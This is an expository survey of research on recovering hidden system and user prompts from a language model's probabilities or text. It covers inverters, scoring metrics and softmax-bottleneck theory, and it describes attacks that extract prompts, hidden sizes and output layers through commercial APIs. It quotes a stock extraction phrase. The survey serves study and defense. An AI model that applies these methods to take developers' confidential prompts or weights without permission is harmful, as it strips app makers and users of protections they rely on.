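# Recovering Hidden Prompts from a Language Model's Probabilities and Text

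## Hidden prompts and what a language model gives out about them

A language model responds to a prompt, which often contains more than what the user typed. A company that builds an assistant on top of a model places standing instructions before the user's first message, and the user does not normally see them. A prompt is also hidden when someone publishes a model's answer but keeps the question private. In both cases the output depends on the hidden text and contains some information about it. Since 2023 researchers have studied how much of the hidden text a person can recover from the output.

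*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) named and first formally stated the problem of recovering a prompt from the probabilities that a model assigns to the next word. Earlier work in computer vision, from 2014 onward, had shown that an image classifier's output scores, though meant only to label a picture, retain enough detail to rebuild a rough copy of it. Earlier in 2023, Morris and others had also rebuilt full sentences from text embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to compare passages by meaning.

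Morris and colleagues tested their method on Llama 2 7B, a small model with public weights that Meta released in 2023. It recovered 27% of test prompts word for word and came close on many others. They called the model's predictions "mostly invertible", a generous description given that most prompts were not recovered exactly. Two years later, in *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) still held that no existing method could reliably recover an input from output text or logits alone.

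### From a prompt to a text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A space before a word can change its token. In an example on an OpenAI help page, "time" is token number 2435 without a space in front of it and 640 with one. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 100,000.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, set out the last steps of the computation in a form that suits the problem. Call the size of the vocabulary V. From everything in the prompt the model computes a vector *h* of D numbers, the final hidden state, where D is much smaller than V. It multiplies *h* by a V-by-D matrix *W*, the unembedding matrix, and so gets one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores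 are the logits, ℓ = *Wh*. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / (exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_V))

The result is the next-token distribution. The program picks one token from it, appends the token to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

OpenAI's help page has the model continue the words "Once upon a". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary held only three tokens:

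| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " time" | 5 | 0.936 | −0.07 | 0.74 |
| " midnight" | 2 | 0.047 | −3.07 | 0.16 |
| " hill" | 1 | 0.017 | −4.07 | 0.10 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here " time". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so " midnight" comes up about once in twenty tries. Before the softmax, the program divides all the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, as in the last column, and one below 1 sharpens it. Interfaces treat a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

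A logprob is the natural logarithm of a probability. The difference between two tokens' logprobs equals the difference between their logits (3 for the first two rows of the table, in either column). A logit bias is a number that the caller of a model may add to a token's logit before the next token is chosen. One of OpenAI's interfaces allows values from −100 to 100, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. In the help page's example, a bias of −100 on both spellings of "time" bans the word, and GPT-3.5 Turbo continues with the opening of Poe's "The Raven" instead. Smaller biases are more informative because they can be used to measure the gap between two logits, even when the interface doesn't display it. In the table, any bias above 3 on " midnight" makes it the greedy choice, so a caller can measure the gap by finding the smallest bias that flips the choice.

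The call on the help page also contains a hidden prompt, an instruction from the developer that comes before the user's words "Once upon a" and tells the model to finish the user's sentences. If this were replaced with an instruction to write recipes, the logits would change across the vocabulary, including those of tokens that will almost never appear in an answer. A reader of the answer sees only the tokens that the program picked, while someone with the whole distribution has V numbers for each of those tokens.

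Morris and colleagues tested whether a model's next-token probabilities still depend on distant words. They took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token distributions before and after the swap at increasing distances from that word. The KL divergence, which gives most of its weight to likely tokens, could fall to zero as the distance grew. The number of differing bits, with each probability stored at 16-bit precision, did not. So changing a distant word can leave the probabilities of likely tokens essentially unchanged while still altering those of unlikely ones. This dependence is necessary for recovering the prompt from the probabilities, but it is only weak evidence that recovery is possible, since a changed bit does not by itself identify the word that changed it.

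### Whose prompt it is, and who wants it

A developer writes the system prompt, which OpenAI defines as instructions that the model should follow whatever the user sends. OpenAI has called it the developer message since its o1 models. A user prompt is the request that a person types, and it is hidden only from people who see only the answer.

Hidden system prompts and hidden user prompts give an outsider different opportunities. Let *f* be the model, *x* the hidden text and *u* a message that the outsider types. If *x* is a system prompt, the outsider can send as many messages as the service permits and collect *f*(*x* + *u*₁), *f*(*x* + *u*₂) and so on, all of which depend on the same *x*. If *x* is a user prompt, the outsider cannot add a message. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, motivate this case with answers that other people have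 published. However, their experiments use 64 sampled answers to each hidden prompt, while someone who finds a published answer usually has only one. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) allows only one output per user prompt. It considers a model that runs in stages on several parties' machines, where the party running the last stage sees the output but not the request.

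App developers have the clearest reason to keep their prompts secret. The system prompt may be much of what distinguishes an app in OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace of customised versions of ChatGPT, and a rival who obtains the prompt can clone the app. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rival needs only a prompt with the same overall meaning, not the exact wording. Ordinary users are also at risk if they paste private material into a request and then share the answer. Zhang and colleagues advise never putting confidential information into a prompt whose outputs will be public.

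Other people want the prompt so that they can audit the model. Morris and colleagues argue that secrecy about prompts hinders attempts to scrutinise, evaluate and regulate language models, and that it can make users lose trust in a service. Nazir and colleagues add that inversion might detect malicious prompts that would make a model behave harmfully. An auditor would use the same methods as the rival, so a defense against the rival would also stop the auditor.

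### What an interface lets an outsider see

Most people reach a commercial model through an API, the interface by which other programs call it, or through an app built on one. Interfaces differ in how much of the computation they return. From most to least per query:

1. The full next-token distribution, one probability for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has this. Commercial interfaces generally withhold it.
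2. Top-K logprobs, that is, the logprobs of the K most likely tokens only. In 2023 Morris and colleagues described a well-known service that returned five. OpenAI's reference page, as of October 2026, offers up to 20 at each position.
3. The top token alone, together with a logit bias setting. The caller sets the temperature to 0 and, for each token, searches by repeated halving for the smallest bias that makes it the winner. The cost is V times the number of bits of precision wanted: for Llama 2 at 16 bits, about half a million queries to read one distribution.
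4. Many sampled texts that depend on the same hidden prompt, with no numbers attached.
5. One text.

The ranking is based on what a single query returns, so it may not predict how well a prompt can be recovered. A few dozen texts together may contain more information about the prompt than one probability distribution does.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows what a reader can learn at the text-only levels. The hidden prompt asks which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is a nonrenewable resource. Three samples from Llama 2 Chat, the version of the model that Meta tuned for conversation, all answer coal and explain what makes a resource nonrenewable. One of them opens by referring to "the options given". A reader could guess from these samples that the prompt was a multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources. But the printed samples break off after a few dozen words and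 none mentions sun or wind, so the reader would have to guess the other two options from what such questions usually contain.

In 2026, outsiders are losing access to the probabilities of the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and logprobs from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but the two strongest models in the guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for programs written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for logprobs and for a logit bias. On Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects any temperature below 1, which rules out greedy decoding. An outsider who wants the hidden prompt of an assistant built on one of these models will mostly be working from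 text. Experiments that read probabilities remain relevant to open-weight models and to any interfaces that still return probabilities.

The methods also differ in how much access to the model they assume the outsider has. Morris and colleagues don't need its weights, but they do need to run the model on prompts they choose to collect training examples. Skapars and colleagues need the weights because their method searches for an input that would reproduce the observed output. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* also assumes access to the weights, and justifies this by pointing out that vendors such as Qwen and DeepSeek publish their models' weights while also running public services. The assumption is reasonable for those vendors, but it excludes GPT-6 and Claude.

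### Inversion and its neighbours

The older way to get a system prompt is adversarial extraction, in which an outsider asks the model for it with a specially worded query, such as a demand to repeat everything above this line. In inversion, the outsider instead collects the model's outputs, which may be answers to ordinary questions, and uses a separate program to infer the prompt from them. In most of the research, that program is an inverter, a second model trained on pairs of known prompts and their outputs.

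Extraction and inversion fail for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues list what can stop extraction: safety training, a line in the system prompt that forbids disclosure, filters on queries or answers, or an app that accepts only questions from a fixed list. Extraction queries also look suspicious because ordinary users do not send them. Morris and colleagues tried 20 extraction strings on Llama 2 7B. On the raw model, the best string, chosen after seeing the results, recovered 36.5% of the hidden prompts exactly, more than their own inverter did. On the chat version, no string recovered any prompt, while the inverter recovered 23%. They had also told the chat version to keep the prompt secret, so the comparison does not separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of chat training, but in either case extraction depended on the target model complying.

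Inversion gets around refusals, but the inverter always produces an answer, and a wrong one can read as well as a right one. In one test by Morris and colleagues, the hidden prompt said that *Of Mice and Men* came out in 1937 and asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize that year. The inverter returned a fluent, similarly structured question about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. An inverter that reads only text also cannot recover an instruction that has not affected the text. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that makes the model a historian until the user types CHANGE, and a futurist afterwards. Someone who does not know the keyword would recover only the historian instruction, while a successful extraction query would return both instructions.

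"Model inversion" can be confusing because the term had a different meaning in earlier privacy research. There it meant constructing an input that yields a given output, often to learn about the training data. In a face-recognition system where each class is one person, the constructed image resembles that person's training photographs. Membership inference, a related attack, tests whether a particular record was in the training set. Language model inversion aims to recover the text that someone gave the model on one occasion, so anything the model retains from training is noise to filter out. Model stealing aims to copy the model's weights or behaviour by querying it many times.

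The most closely related work starts from the hidden state *h* instead of the output. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered ten-token inputs to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from its last-layer hidden states. Their exact-match rate rose from 66.9% to 97.5% as the method considered more candidate tokens. Even the lower rate is well above the 27% that Morris and colleagues reached from a single next-token distribution, though the texts were very short and the method had one hidden vector for every input token. Ordinary interfaces do not return hidden states, but Nazir and colleagues prove that a few thousand logprobs from one generation step are normally enough to determine that step's final hidden state, up to a linear transformation.

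## How a recovered prompt is scored

Morris and colleagues' inverter recovered 27% of prompts word for word. That figure doesn't distinguish among its other attempts, which ranged from near-copies to fluent questions about the wrong author. Researchers use several scores to describe that range, and which of two methods looks better sometimes depends on the score.

### Comparing the words

Exact match is the share of test prompts for which the recovered text is identical to the original. It is easy to interpret but counts a harmless rewording as a failure. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the hidden prompt is "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?" Their inverter, output2prompt, was given GPT-3.5's answers and returned "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea?" Exact match also falls quickly as prompts get longer. If an inverter got each token right 98% of the time, independently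 of the others, it would recover about 55% of 30-token prompts exactly, but fewer than 2% of 200-token prompts.

Token F1 gives partial credit. Let the original have *o* tokens, the recovered text *r* tokens, and let *m* be the number they share. Precision is the proportion of recovered tokens that are in the original, *m*/*r*. Recall is the proportion of original tokens that are in the recovered text, *m*/*o*. F1 is their harmonic mean:

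F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*m* / (*o* + *r*)

Morris and colleagues print a case where the hidden prompt was "Come up with an essay on the importance of emotions in decision-making" and their inverter returned "Write an essay about the importance of empathy". Counting whole words for simplicity, the original has 12 and the recovery has 8, and they share five ("an", "essay", "the", "importance", "of"). Precision is 5/8, recall is 5/12 and F1 is 10/20, or 0.50. Exact match is 0. (Both strings also end in the words "No input", apparently left over from the dataset's format. Including them raises F1 to 0.58.)

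F1 weights all words equally, so missing a name lowers the score no more than missing "the". The question about John Steinbeck that was recovered as one about J.D. Salinger has 27 words. The recovered version has 32, and the two share 15, for an F1 of 0.51. That is practically the same as the essay's score, although the recovered question has the wrong author, book, date and prize. The shared words are mostly general phrasing, such as "given that", "published in" and "can it be concluded". The question about the sea god, whose recovery lost nothing of substance, scores 0.74.

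BLEU, a metric from machine translation, calculates what fraction of the recovered text's runs of one, two, three and four words also appear in the original. It takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and lowers the score if the recovered text is shorter than the original. For the essay the fractions are 5/8, 3/7, 1/6 and 0/5, so BLEU is 0 unless the software replaces the zero with a small number, as many programs do. BLEU depends heavily on length. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of output2prompt on system prompts of about 200 tokens, and it wrote roughly 200 tokens however long the original was. Its BLEU was 36.7 on prompts averaging 192 tokens, 24.7 on prompts averaging 108, and 14.0 on prompts averaging 433.

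ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the essay, that sequence is the same five words, so recall is again 5/12. If the recovered text had the right words in the wrong order, its ROUGE-L would drop but its token F1 would not change.

### An "Exact" score that may not be exact match

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained an inverter that starts from a response and predicts the previous token instead of the next one. They tested it on Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a small open-weight model, with 100 prompts from the ShareGPT collection, and reported 64.77 for "Exact" and 63.64 for token F1.

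Under the usual definitions, average F1 cannot be lower than exact match, because a prompt that the inverter recovers exactly scores 1 on both measures, and any other prompt scores 0 on exact match and at least 0 on F1. The figure of 64.77% also cannot be a share of 100 whole prompts. The paper's appendix defines exact match in the usual way, as a check that two prompts are identical token for token, which can only give 0 or 1. But it also describes individual scores as "close to 1".

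"Exact" is plausibly an average over tokens, such as the proportion of positions where the recovered token matches the original, though this is only an inference. The paper's token F1 also looks unusual. For its best-trained version of output2prompt, used as a baseline, the paper reports a ROUGE-L of 69.92 but a token F1 of 21.00. Every word in a common sequence is also a shared word, so an ordinary F1 should be about as high as ROUGE-L or higher. Scoring position by position would explain the gap, because one extra word at the start of a recovered prompt would shift all the later words out of position. Whatever the cause, the 64.77 is not comparable with the 27% from Morris and colleagues or with any other paper's exact match.

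Averages can be misleading even when the definitions are clear. In the same appendix, the scores of individual prompts fall into two groups, a large one near the maximum and a smaller tail of low values. So an average in the sixties does not mean that the inverter typically recovers two-thirds of a prompt.

### Comparing the meaning

To compare meanings, a program turns each prompt into an embedding and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

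cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Papers usually multiply the cosine similarity by 100. Morris and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use OpenAI's embedding model ada-002. A rewording of the prompt should score close to 100, but poor guesses also score highly. As a baseline, Morris and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a few worked examples and the target model's most likely next tokens, then asked for the prompt. On the main test set, these guesses scored 75 to 79, although none was exactly right and the highest token F1 was 25. The trained inverter, logit2text, was the best method of 2023 and scored 94 to 95, less than 20 points above this very weak baseline.

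Cosine similarity can also rank methods in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar baseline, in which a language model saw two examples of outputs with their prompts. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline had a slightly higher cosine similarity than logit2text (94.1 against 93.5), but it recovered 4% of the prompts exactly, compared with 26.6% for logit2text. Morris and colleagues found a starker case with the raw Llama 2 7B. On a set of coding prompts, their extraction strings recovered 12.7% of prompts exactly on average, with a cosine similarity of 55.7, while GPT-4's guesses recovered none and scored 77.0. This is probably because the extraction strings often produced irrelevant text when they failed, whereas GPT-4 always produced something that looked like a prompt.

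Cosine similarity also changes little when a recovered prompt omits content. The output2prompt method still scored 97.4 when it condensed system prompts averaging 433 tokens to about 204, compared with 97.8 on prompts of the length it had trained on. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting cosine similarity because they considered it saturated. Suhail and colleagues report it alongside BERT F1, which matches tokens with similar contextual embeddings and computes an F1 score from the matches.

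Zhang and colleagues added a score called LLM Eval. They show GPT-4o the original and the recovered prompt and ask: "Are prompt A and prompt B likely to produce similar outputs?" GPT-4o may answer YES, NO or UNCLEAR, and the score is the percentage of YES answers. The score is meant to capture behaviour, but GPT-4o is shown only the prompts, not their outputs.

LLM Eval and cosine similarity often moved in opposite directions when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned output2prompt (trained it further) on a small sample of the kind of prompt it would face. The first two rows below cover user prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, and the last two cover system prompts to GPT-3.5.

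| Test set | Cosine similarity, before → after | LLM Eval, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 84.2 → 88.8 | 43.8 → 39.5 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 83.3 → 94.6 | 63.0 → 81.0 |
| Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts | 83.9 → 92.0 | 77.2 → 54.5 |
| Real GPTs | 89.9 → 88.8 | 65.5 → 62.1 |

The drop in the last row amounts to one prompt out of 29, but the drop in the third row is too large to dismiss. Before fine-tuning, the recovered system prompts read like catalogue entries and opened with "GPT Description:". Afterwards, many opened with "I want you to act as", as prompts in the Awesome set do. Some of the rise in cosine similarity may come from this change in format.

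Zhang and colleagues attribute the falls to GPT-4o, which they find often mislabels similar prompts. Their example is a system prompt for a "Talent Coach" that takes a job title and suggests what a curriculum for it should include, along with questions a candidate should be able to answer. GPT-4o answered YES for the version recovered before fine-tuning and NO for the version recovered after, although the second had the higher cosine similarity (94.6 against 85.7). Zhang and colleagues then tried the same query with the original and both recovered prompts and got similar answers. But the query explicitly asked for a curriculum, an instruction missing from both recovered versions, so the similar answers are poor evidence that the prompts are equivalent. GPT-4o was still inconsistent, because it passed one version and failed the other although both lacked that instruction.

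### Running the recovered prompt

A more direct test is to run the recovered prompt through the target model and compare the new response with the original one. Suhail and colleagues call this closed-loop evaluation. It follows from how they define the task. For an observed response *y*, they accept any prompt in the set

{ *x* : *S*(*P*(· | *x*), *y*) ≤ ε }

where *P*(· | *x*) is the target model's distribution over responses to *x* and ε is a tolerance. They describe *S* as a measure of similarity, but the inequality makes sense only if *S* is a distance, with small values for close responses. A prompt in this set is functionally equivalent to the original as far as that response goes, whatever its wording.

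Closed-loop scoring is the only score here that doesn't require the original prompt. Someone with only a published answer can check a guess by querying the model that wrote it. This is useful because many prompts can fit one answer. Suhail and colleagues' inverter produced seven candidate prompts from a single response about finding out competitors' prices. One was identical to the original, and another was mainly about marketing strategies to attract clients. Running all seven through the model could eliminate some, though it might not single out the right one.

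The result depends on how the responses are compared. Suhail and colleagues also tested a search method that recovered almost none of the original wording (BLEU 2.4 between prompts, against 63.1 for their inverter). Its responses were as close to the originals as the inverter's by cosine similarity (about 88 for both), but much further away by BLEU (14 against 65). When a model samples its answers, even the original prompt will not produce the same response twice, so a closed-loop score should be compared with its practical ceiling, the similarity between two responses to the original prompt.

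One matching response is weak evidence that a system prompt has been recovered correctly, because the prompt governs every conversation and two prompts may differ only on messages that nobody has tried. For example, a prompt that tells the model to act as a historian but become a futurist on the word CHANGE may be indistinguishable from an ordinary historian prompt until someone sends that word.

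### Same behaviour or same words

Functional equivalence is the right standard for cloning an app, because customers of the copy see only its answers. But a recovered prompt can keep the app's general purpose and lose an important rule. One hidden prompt in the tests by Zhang and colleagues sets up the assistant as an expert in web programming and forbids it to say that it doesn't know something. Output2prompt's recoveries describe the expertise well but omit the prohibition. That omission would probably matter to someone auditing the assistant, even if it might not matter to a rival.

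Finding a name or a secret requires the exact words. Suppose a system prompt contains a password and an order never to reveal it. The model will behave nearly the same whatever the password is, so a recovered prompt with the wrong password could pass almost any test of behaviour. Word overlap is not much better. In another example from Morris and colleagues, a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship was recovered as one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program". The recovered question has a word-level F1 of 0.63, higher than the essay's, but it names the wrong person. Exact match on the whole prompt would be too strict, because a stray comma elsewhere would fail a prompt that has the right password. Reporting how often the name or secret appears intact would be more informative.

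### The test prompts

A score also depends on which prompts the researchers test. Eight collections recur in this research:

| Test set | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | 2.33 million user and system prompts from 12 public collections | Prompts like those in training |
| Alpaca Code | Requests to write or edit code | A narrow subject outside the training set |
| Anthropic HH | Requests from Anthropic's research on helpful and harmless assistants, many of them toxic | Requests that a chat model may refuse |
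| ShareGPT | Requests that ChatGPT users shared on a website | Untidy real requests |
| Unnatural Instructions | Task descriptions that an OpenAI model wrote from seed examples | Machine-written, formulaic requests |
| Synthetic GPTs | About 26,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote from the names and descriptions of real apps | Longer system prompts in one format |
| Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts | 153 prompts that assign the model a role | System prompts in a different style |
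| Real GPTs | 79 English system prompts from the GPT Store | System prompts of actual apps |

Morris and colleagues built Instructions-2M and held out 1% of it for testing. They used Alpaca Code and Anthropic HH to test whether an inverter works on prompts unlike its training data. Alpaca is part of Instructions-2M, but Nazir and colleagues point out that Alpaca Code is not.

Zhang and colleagues test an inverter trained on Instructions-2M with prompts from ShareGPT and Unnatural Instructions, but these test sets are not fully independent because both are among the sources of Instructions-2M. The inverter was trained on only 30,000 prompts, a little over 1% of the collection, so few test prompts are likely to have been in its training data. That data may still have included others of the same kind, which would make these tests somewhat easier than a new dataset.

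For the Synthetic GPTs dataset, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to begin every prompt with "GPT Description:" and to write about 200 tokens, so an inverter can earn part of its score by learning this template. GPT-3.5 was also the main target model, so it wrote both the hidden prompts and the answers from which output2prompt had to recover them. The real GPT Store prompts avoid both problems, but only 29 were left for testing after Zhang and colleagues set aside 50 for fine-tuning, so each prompt accounts for 3.4 points of a percentage score.

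## Theory: the low-rank structure of model outputs

Llama 2 7B computes its next-token distribution, a list of 32,000 probabilities, from a final hidden vector with only 4,096 entries. A fraction of the probabilities therefore determines the rest, so an outsider can learn everything the distribution reveals about the prompt from that fraction.

If *c*₁ to *c*_D are the columns of the unembedding matrix *W*, the logits ℓ = *Wh* can be written as

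ℓ = h₁*c*₁ + h₂*c*₂ + … + h_D*c*_D

The columns are the same for every prompt. Only the D weights h₁ to h_D change, so every logit vector the model can produce lies in the same D-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space. Yang and colleagues formalised this constraint, now usually called the softmax bottleneck, in 2018.

Early work studied how much the bottleneck limits a model. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) restates that when D is much smaller than V, the model cannot assign arbitrary probabilities to the whole vocabulary, however well the rest of the network is trained. But if D is at least 2, a model can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, so greedy decoding need not get worse. The constraint mostly affects how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens.

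### From probabilities back to the hidden vector

Outsiders see probabilities, not logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_i = ℓ_i − *c*, where *c* = log(exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_V))

The number *c* is the same for every token, but it depends on *h* in a nonlinear way, so logprobs are not linear in *h*. Subtracting one token's logprob from all the others removes *c*. With the last token, V, as the reference and *w*_i for row *i* of *W*,

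log p_i − log p_V = ℓ_i − ℓ_V = (*w*_i − *w*_V) · *h*

These V − 1 differences form the additive log-ratio of the distribution, alr(*p*). Each difference is a fixed linear function of *h*.

Nazir and colleagues reach the same result by a more general route. Their theorem states that for any set 𝒟 of D tokens, the log-ratios of those tokens are a linear transformation of *h*. The proof has five steps:

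1. Treat the probability distributions over V tokens as a vector space with unusual operations. To "add" two distributions, multiply them entry by entry and rescale the result to sum to 1. To "multiply" a distribution by a number λ, raise each entry to the power λ and rescale.
2. Under these operations the softmax is linear. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the exponential of λ times a logit is a power, so adding or scaling logits has the matching effect on the probabilities.
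3. The log-ratio is linear too. Logarithms turn products back into sums and powers back into multiples, while the rescaling factor cancels because it affects both tokens equally.
4. Multiplication by *W* is also linear, and linear maps applied one after another make a linear map. So there is a matrix *A*, with V − 1 rows and D columns, for which alr(softmax(*Wh*)) = *Ah*.
5. Keep only the D rows of *A* that belong to the tokens in 𝒟. This leaves a square matrix *A*_𝒟, and alr(*p*)_𝒟 = *A*_𝒟*h*.

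If *A*_𝒟 is invertible, the D log-ratios contain the same information as *h*. An outsider needs D + 1 logprobs to compute them, one for each chosen token and one for the reference. The theorem guarantees only that the relationship is linear, and the inversion fails if the chosen rows are linearly dependent.

Someone who does not know *W* also does not know *A*_𝒟, so they obtain *h* only in unknown coordinates. An inverter such as PILS can still learn to use these coordinates from examples, because they are the same for every prompt and every generation step.

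### A model with four tokens

Take D = 2, V = 4 and *h* = (2, 1), with token 4 as the reference:

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit | Probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio in terms of *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.225 | 1 | h₂ |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.083 | 0 | 2h₂ − h₁ |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.610 | 2 | 2h₂ |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.083 | – | – |

Suppose someone knows *W* and sees the log-ratios of tokens 1 and 2. Token 1 gives h₂ = 1. Token 2 then gives 0 = 2 − h₁, so h₁ = 2. They can now use *W* and *h* to calculate that token 3 has a log-ratio of 2.

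Tokens 1 and 3 aren't enough to recover both h₁ and h₂. Their log-ratios are h₂ and 2h₂, so the second adds no information and h₁ could be anything.

Exact dependence may be rare in a real model, but near-dependence causes a similar problem. If row 3 were (1.01, 1), its log-ratio would be 0.01h₁ + 2h₂, or 2.02. Tokens 1 and 3 would determine *h* in principle, but a rounding error of 0.01 in token 3's log-ratio would change the estimate of h₁ by 1. Nazir and colleagues found that their inverter did better with D + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first D tokens in the vocabulary. They think some of the first D tokens have almost dependent rows. The 100 extra tokens make it more likely that the chosen rows cover every direction of *h*.

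The table also shows that the bottleneck rules out some outputs. Whatever *h* is, the log-ratio of token 3 is twice that of token 1, so p₁² = p₃p₄. No prompt could therefore make this model output the probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Token 1 can also never be the single most likely token, because its logit is always the average of the logits of tokens 3 and 4. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, point out that an outsider could find such "unargmaxable" tokens from a model's outputs alone.

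### The hidden size

An outsider can measure D by querying the model with *n* different prompts, collecting the logit vectors as the columns of a matrix *Q*, and computing its rank, the maximum number of linearly independent columns. Each column is *W* times a hidden vector, so *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors. The rank of *Q* therefore cannot exceed D, and it equals D if the prompts are numerous and varied enough and *W* has rank D. In the four-token model, any third output is a combination of two independent earlier ones.

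With real outputs, rounding errors make every new column look slightly independent of the rest. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore compute the singular values of *Q* and look for the sharpest drop. These values measure how much the columns vary in each of a set of perpendicular directions. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th value. Their estimate of the hidden size was off by at most one on five of six open-weight models. On GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768 and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

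They then applied the method to OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's approval to extract weights. They found hidden sizes of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed before. They also report finding the exact hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Finlayson and colleagues, working independently at the same time, collected nearly 6,000 distributions from GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's hidden size was actually 4,096, because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only add apparent dimensions. About 500 of the outputs would have to be faulty for this to be right. They offer this as a possible explanation but don't demonstrate it, so the measurement is better treated as an upper limit.

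These attacks needed a logit bias setting, which major providers have since removed or restricted. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the hidden size from a single logprob per generated token. They prompt the model with strings of unusual characters, which make its predictions nearly uniform, and sample repeatedly until the same large set of tokens has appeared after many different prompts. They arrange the logprobs of those tokens in a matrix and, because its singular values are noisy, multiply it by its transpose to amplify the signal. The eigenvalues of the product still show no clean drop, so the researchers use a custom rule to locate where the large values give way to a flat tail.

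The average error across 32 open-weight models was 23%, and the estimate was exact for four. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. The low-rank structure therefore remains detectable through a very narrow interface, but the estimates are far less precise than those from full distributions.

### The output layer

The singular value decomposition of *Q* also recovers *W* up to multiplication by an unknown invertible D-by-D matrix *G*, giving the V-by-D matrix *WG*. Carlini and colleagues extracted this layer from ada and babbage for under $20 and estimated that extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

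*G* remains unknown because different pairs of *W* and *h* can produce identical outputs. In the four-token model, changing the rows of *W* to (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0) and changing *h* to (1, 1) still gives logits of 2, 1, 3 and 1. In general, multiplying *WG* by *G*⁻¹*h* gives the same logits as multiplying *W* by *h*.

A second constraint narrows the choice of *G*. Almost all current models normalise their hidden vector just before the output layer, which puts it on a sphere (or, after a learned rescaling, an ellipsoid). Multiplying by *W* turns this into an ellipsoid in logit space. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that fitting this ellipsoid leaves only a rotation undetermined. A sphere looks the same after any rotation, so no collection of logits can determine which one is correct.

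The attack doesn't extend easily to the layers underneath. Khilar built a toy network with one nonlinear layer below the output layer. In one of that layer's weight matrices, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom could vary without changing any output. Khilar doesn't claim to prove that recovery is impossible in real models, but the example suggests that a better algorithm alone would not solve the problem.

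### A signature that identifies the model

The relationship p₁² = p₃p₄ holds for every output of the four-token model but would fail for most outputs of a different model. A real model has many more such relationships. A distribution over V tokens has V − 1 log-ratios, and D of them normally determine the rest, so every output satisfies V − 1 − D equations, or 27,903 for Llama 2 7B. Another model's output is very unlikely to satisfy them all.

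Finlayson and colleagues call the set of outputs that a model can produce its image. To test whether the image works as a signature of the model, they used the many published checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which are copies of its weights saved during training. They took an output from one checkpoint and tried to write it as a combination of outputs from each checkpoint in turn. This worked only for the checkpoint that produced the output, and failed even for the ones saved just before and after it.

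This gives an auditor a way to notice some changes behind an interface without recovering any text:

| What changes for the same query | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | No update |
| The logits only | A new hidden prompt, or training that left *W* alone |
| The image, by a low-rank amount | A LoRA update, which adds a low-rank matrix to the weights |
| The image as a whole | Full fine-tuning |

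The second row covers hidden prompts. A system prompt changes *h* but cannot change *W*, so an assistant's outputs stay in the same image whatever its instructions are. The image can therefore identify the underlying model even if the hidden prompt tells the model to give another name. It cannot distinguish a new system prompt from retraining of the earlier layers. The auditor would also have to allow for slight differences in the probabilities returned for the same query, which Finlayson and colleagues found in OpenAI's interface.

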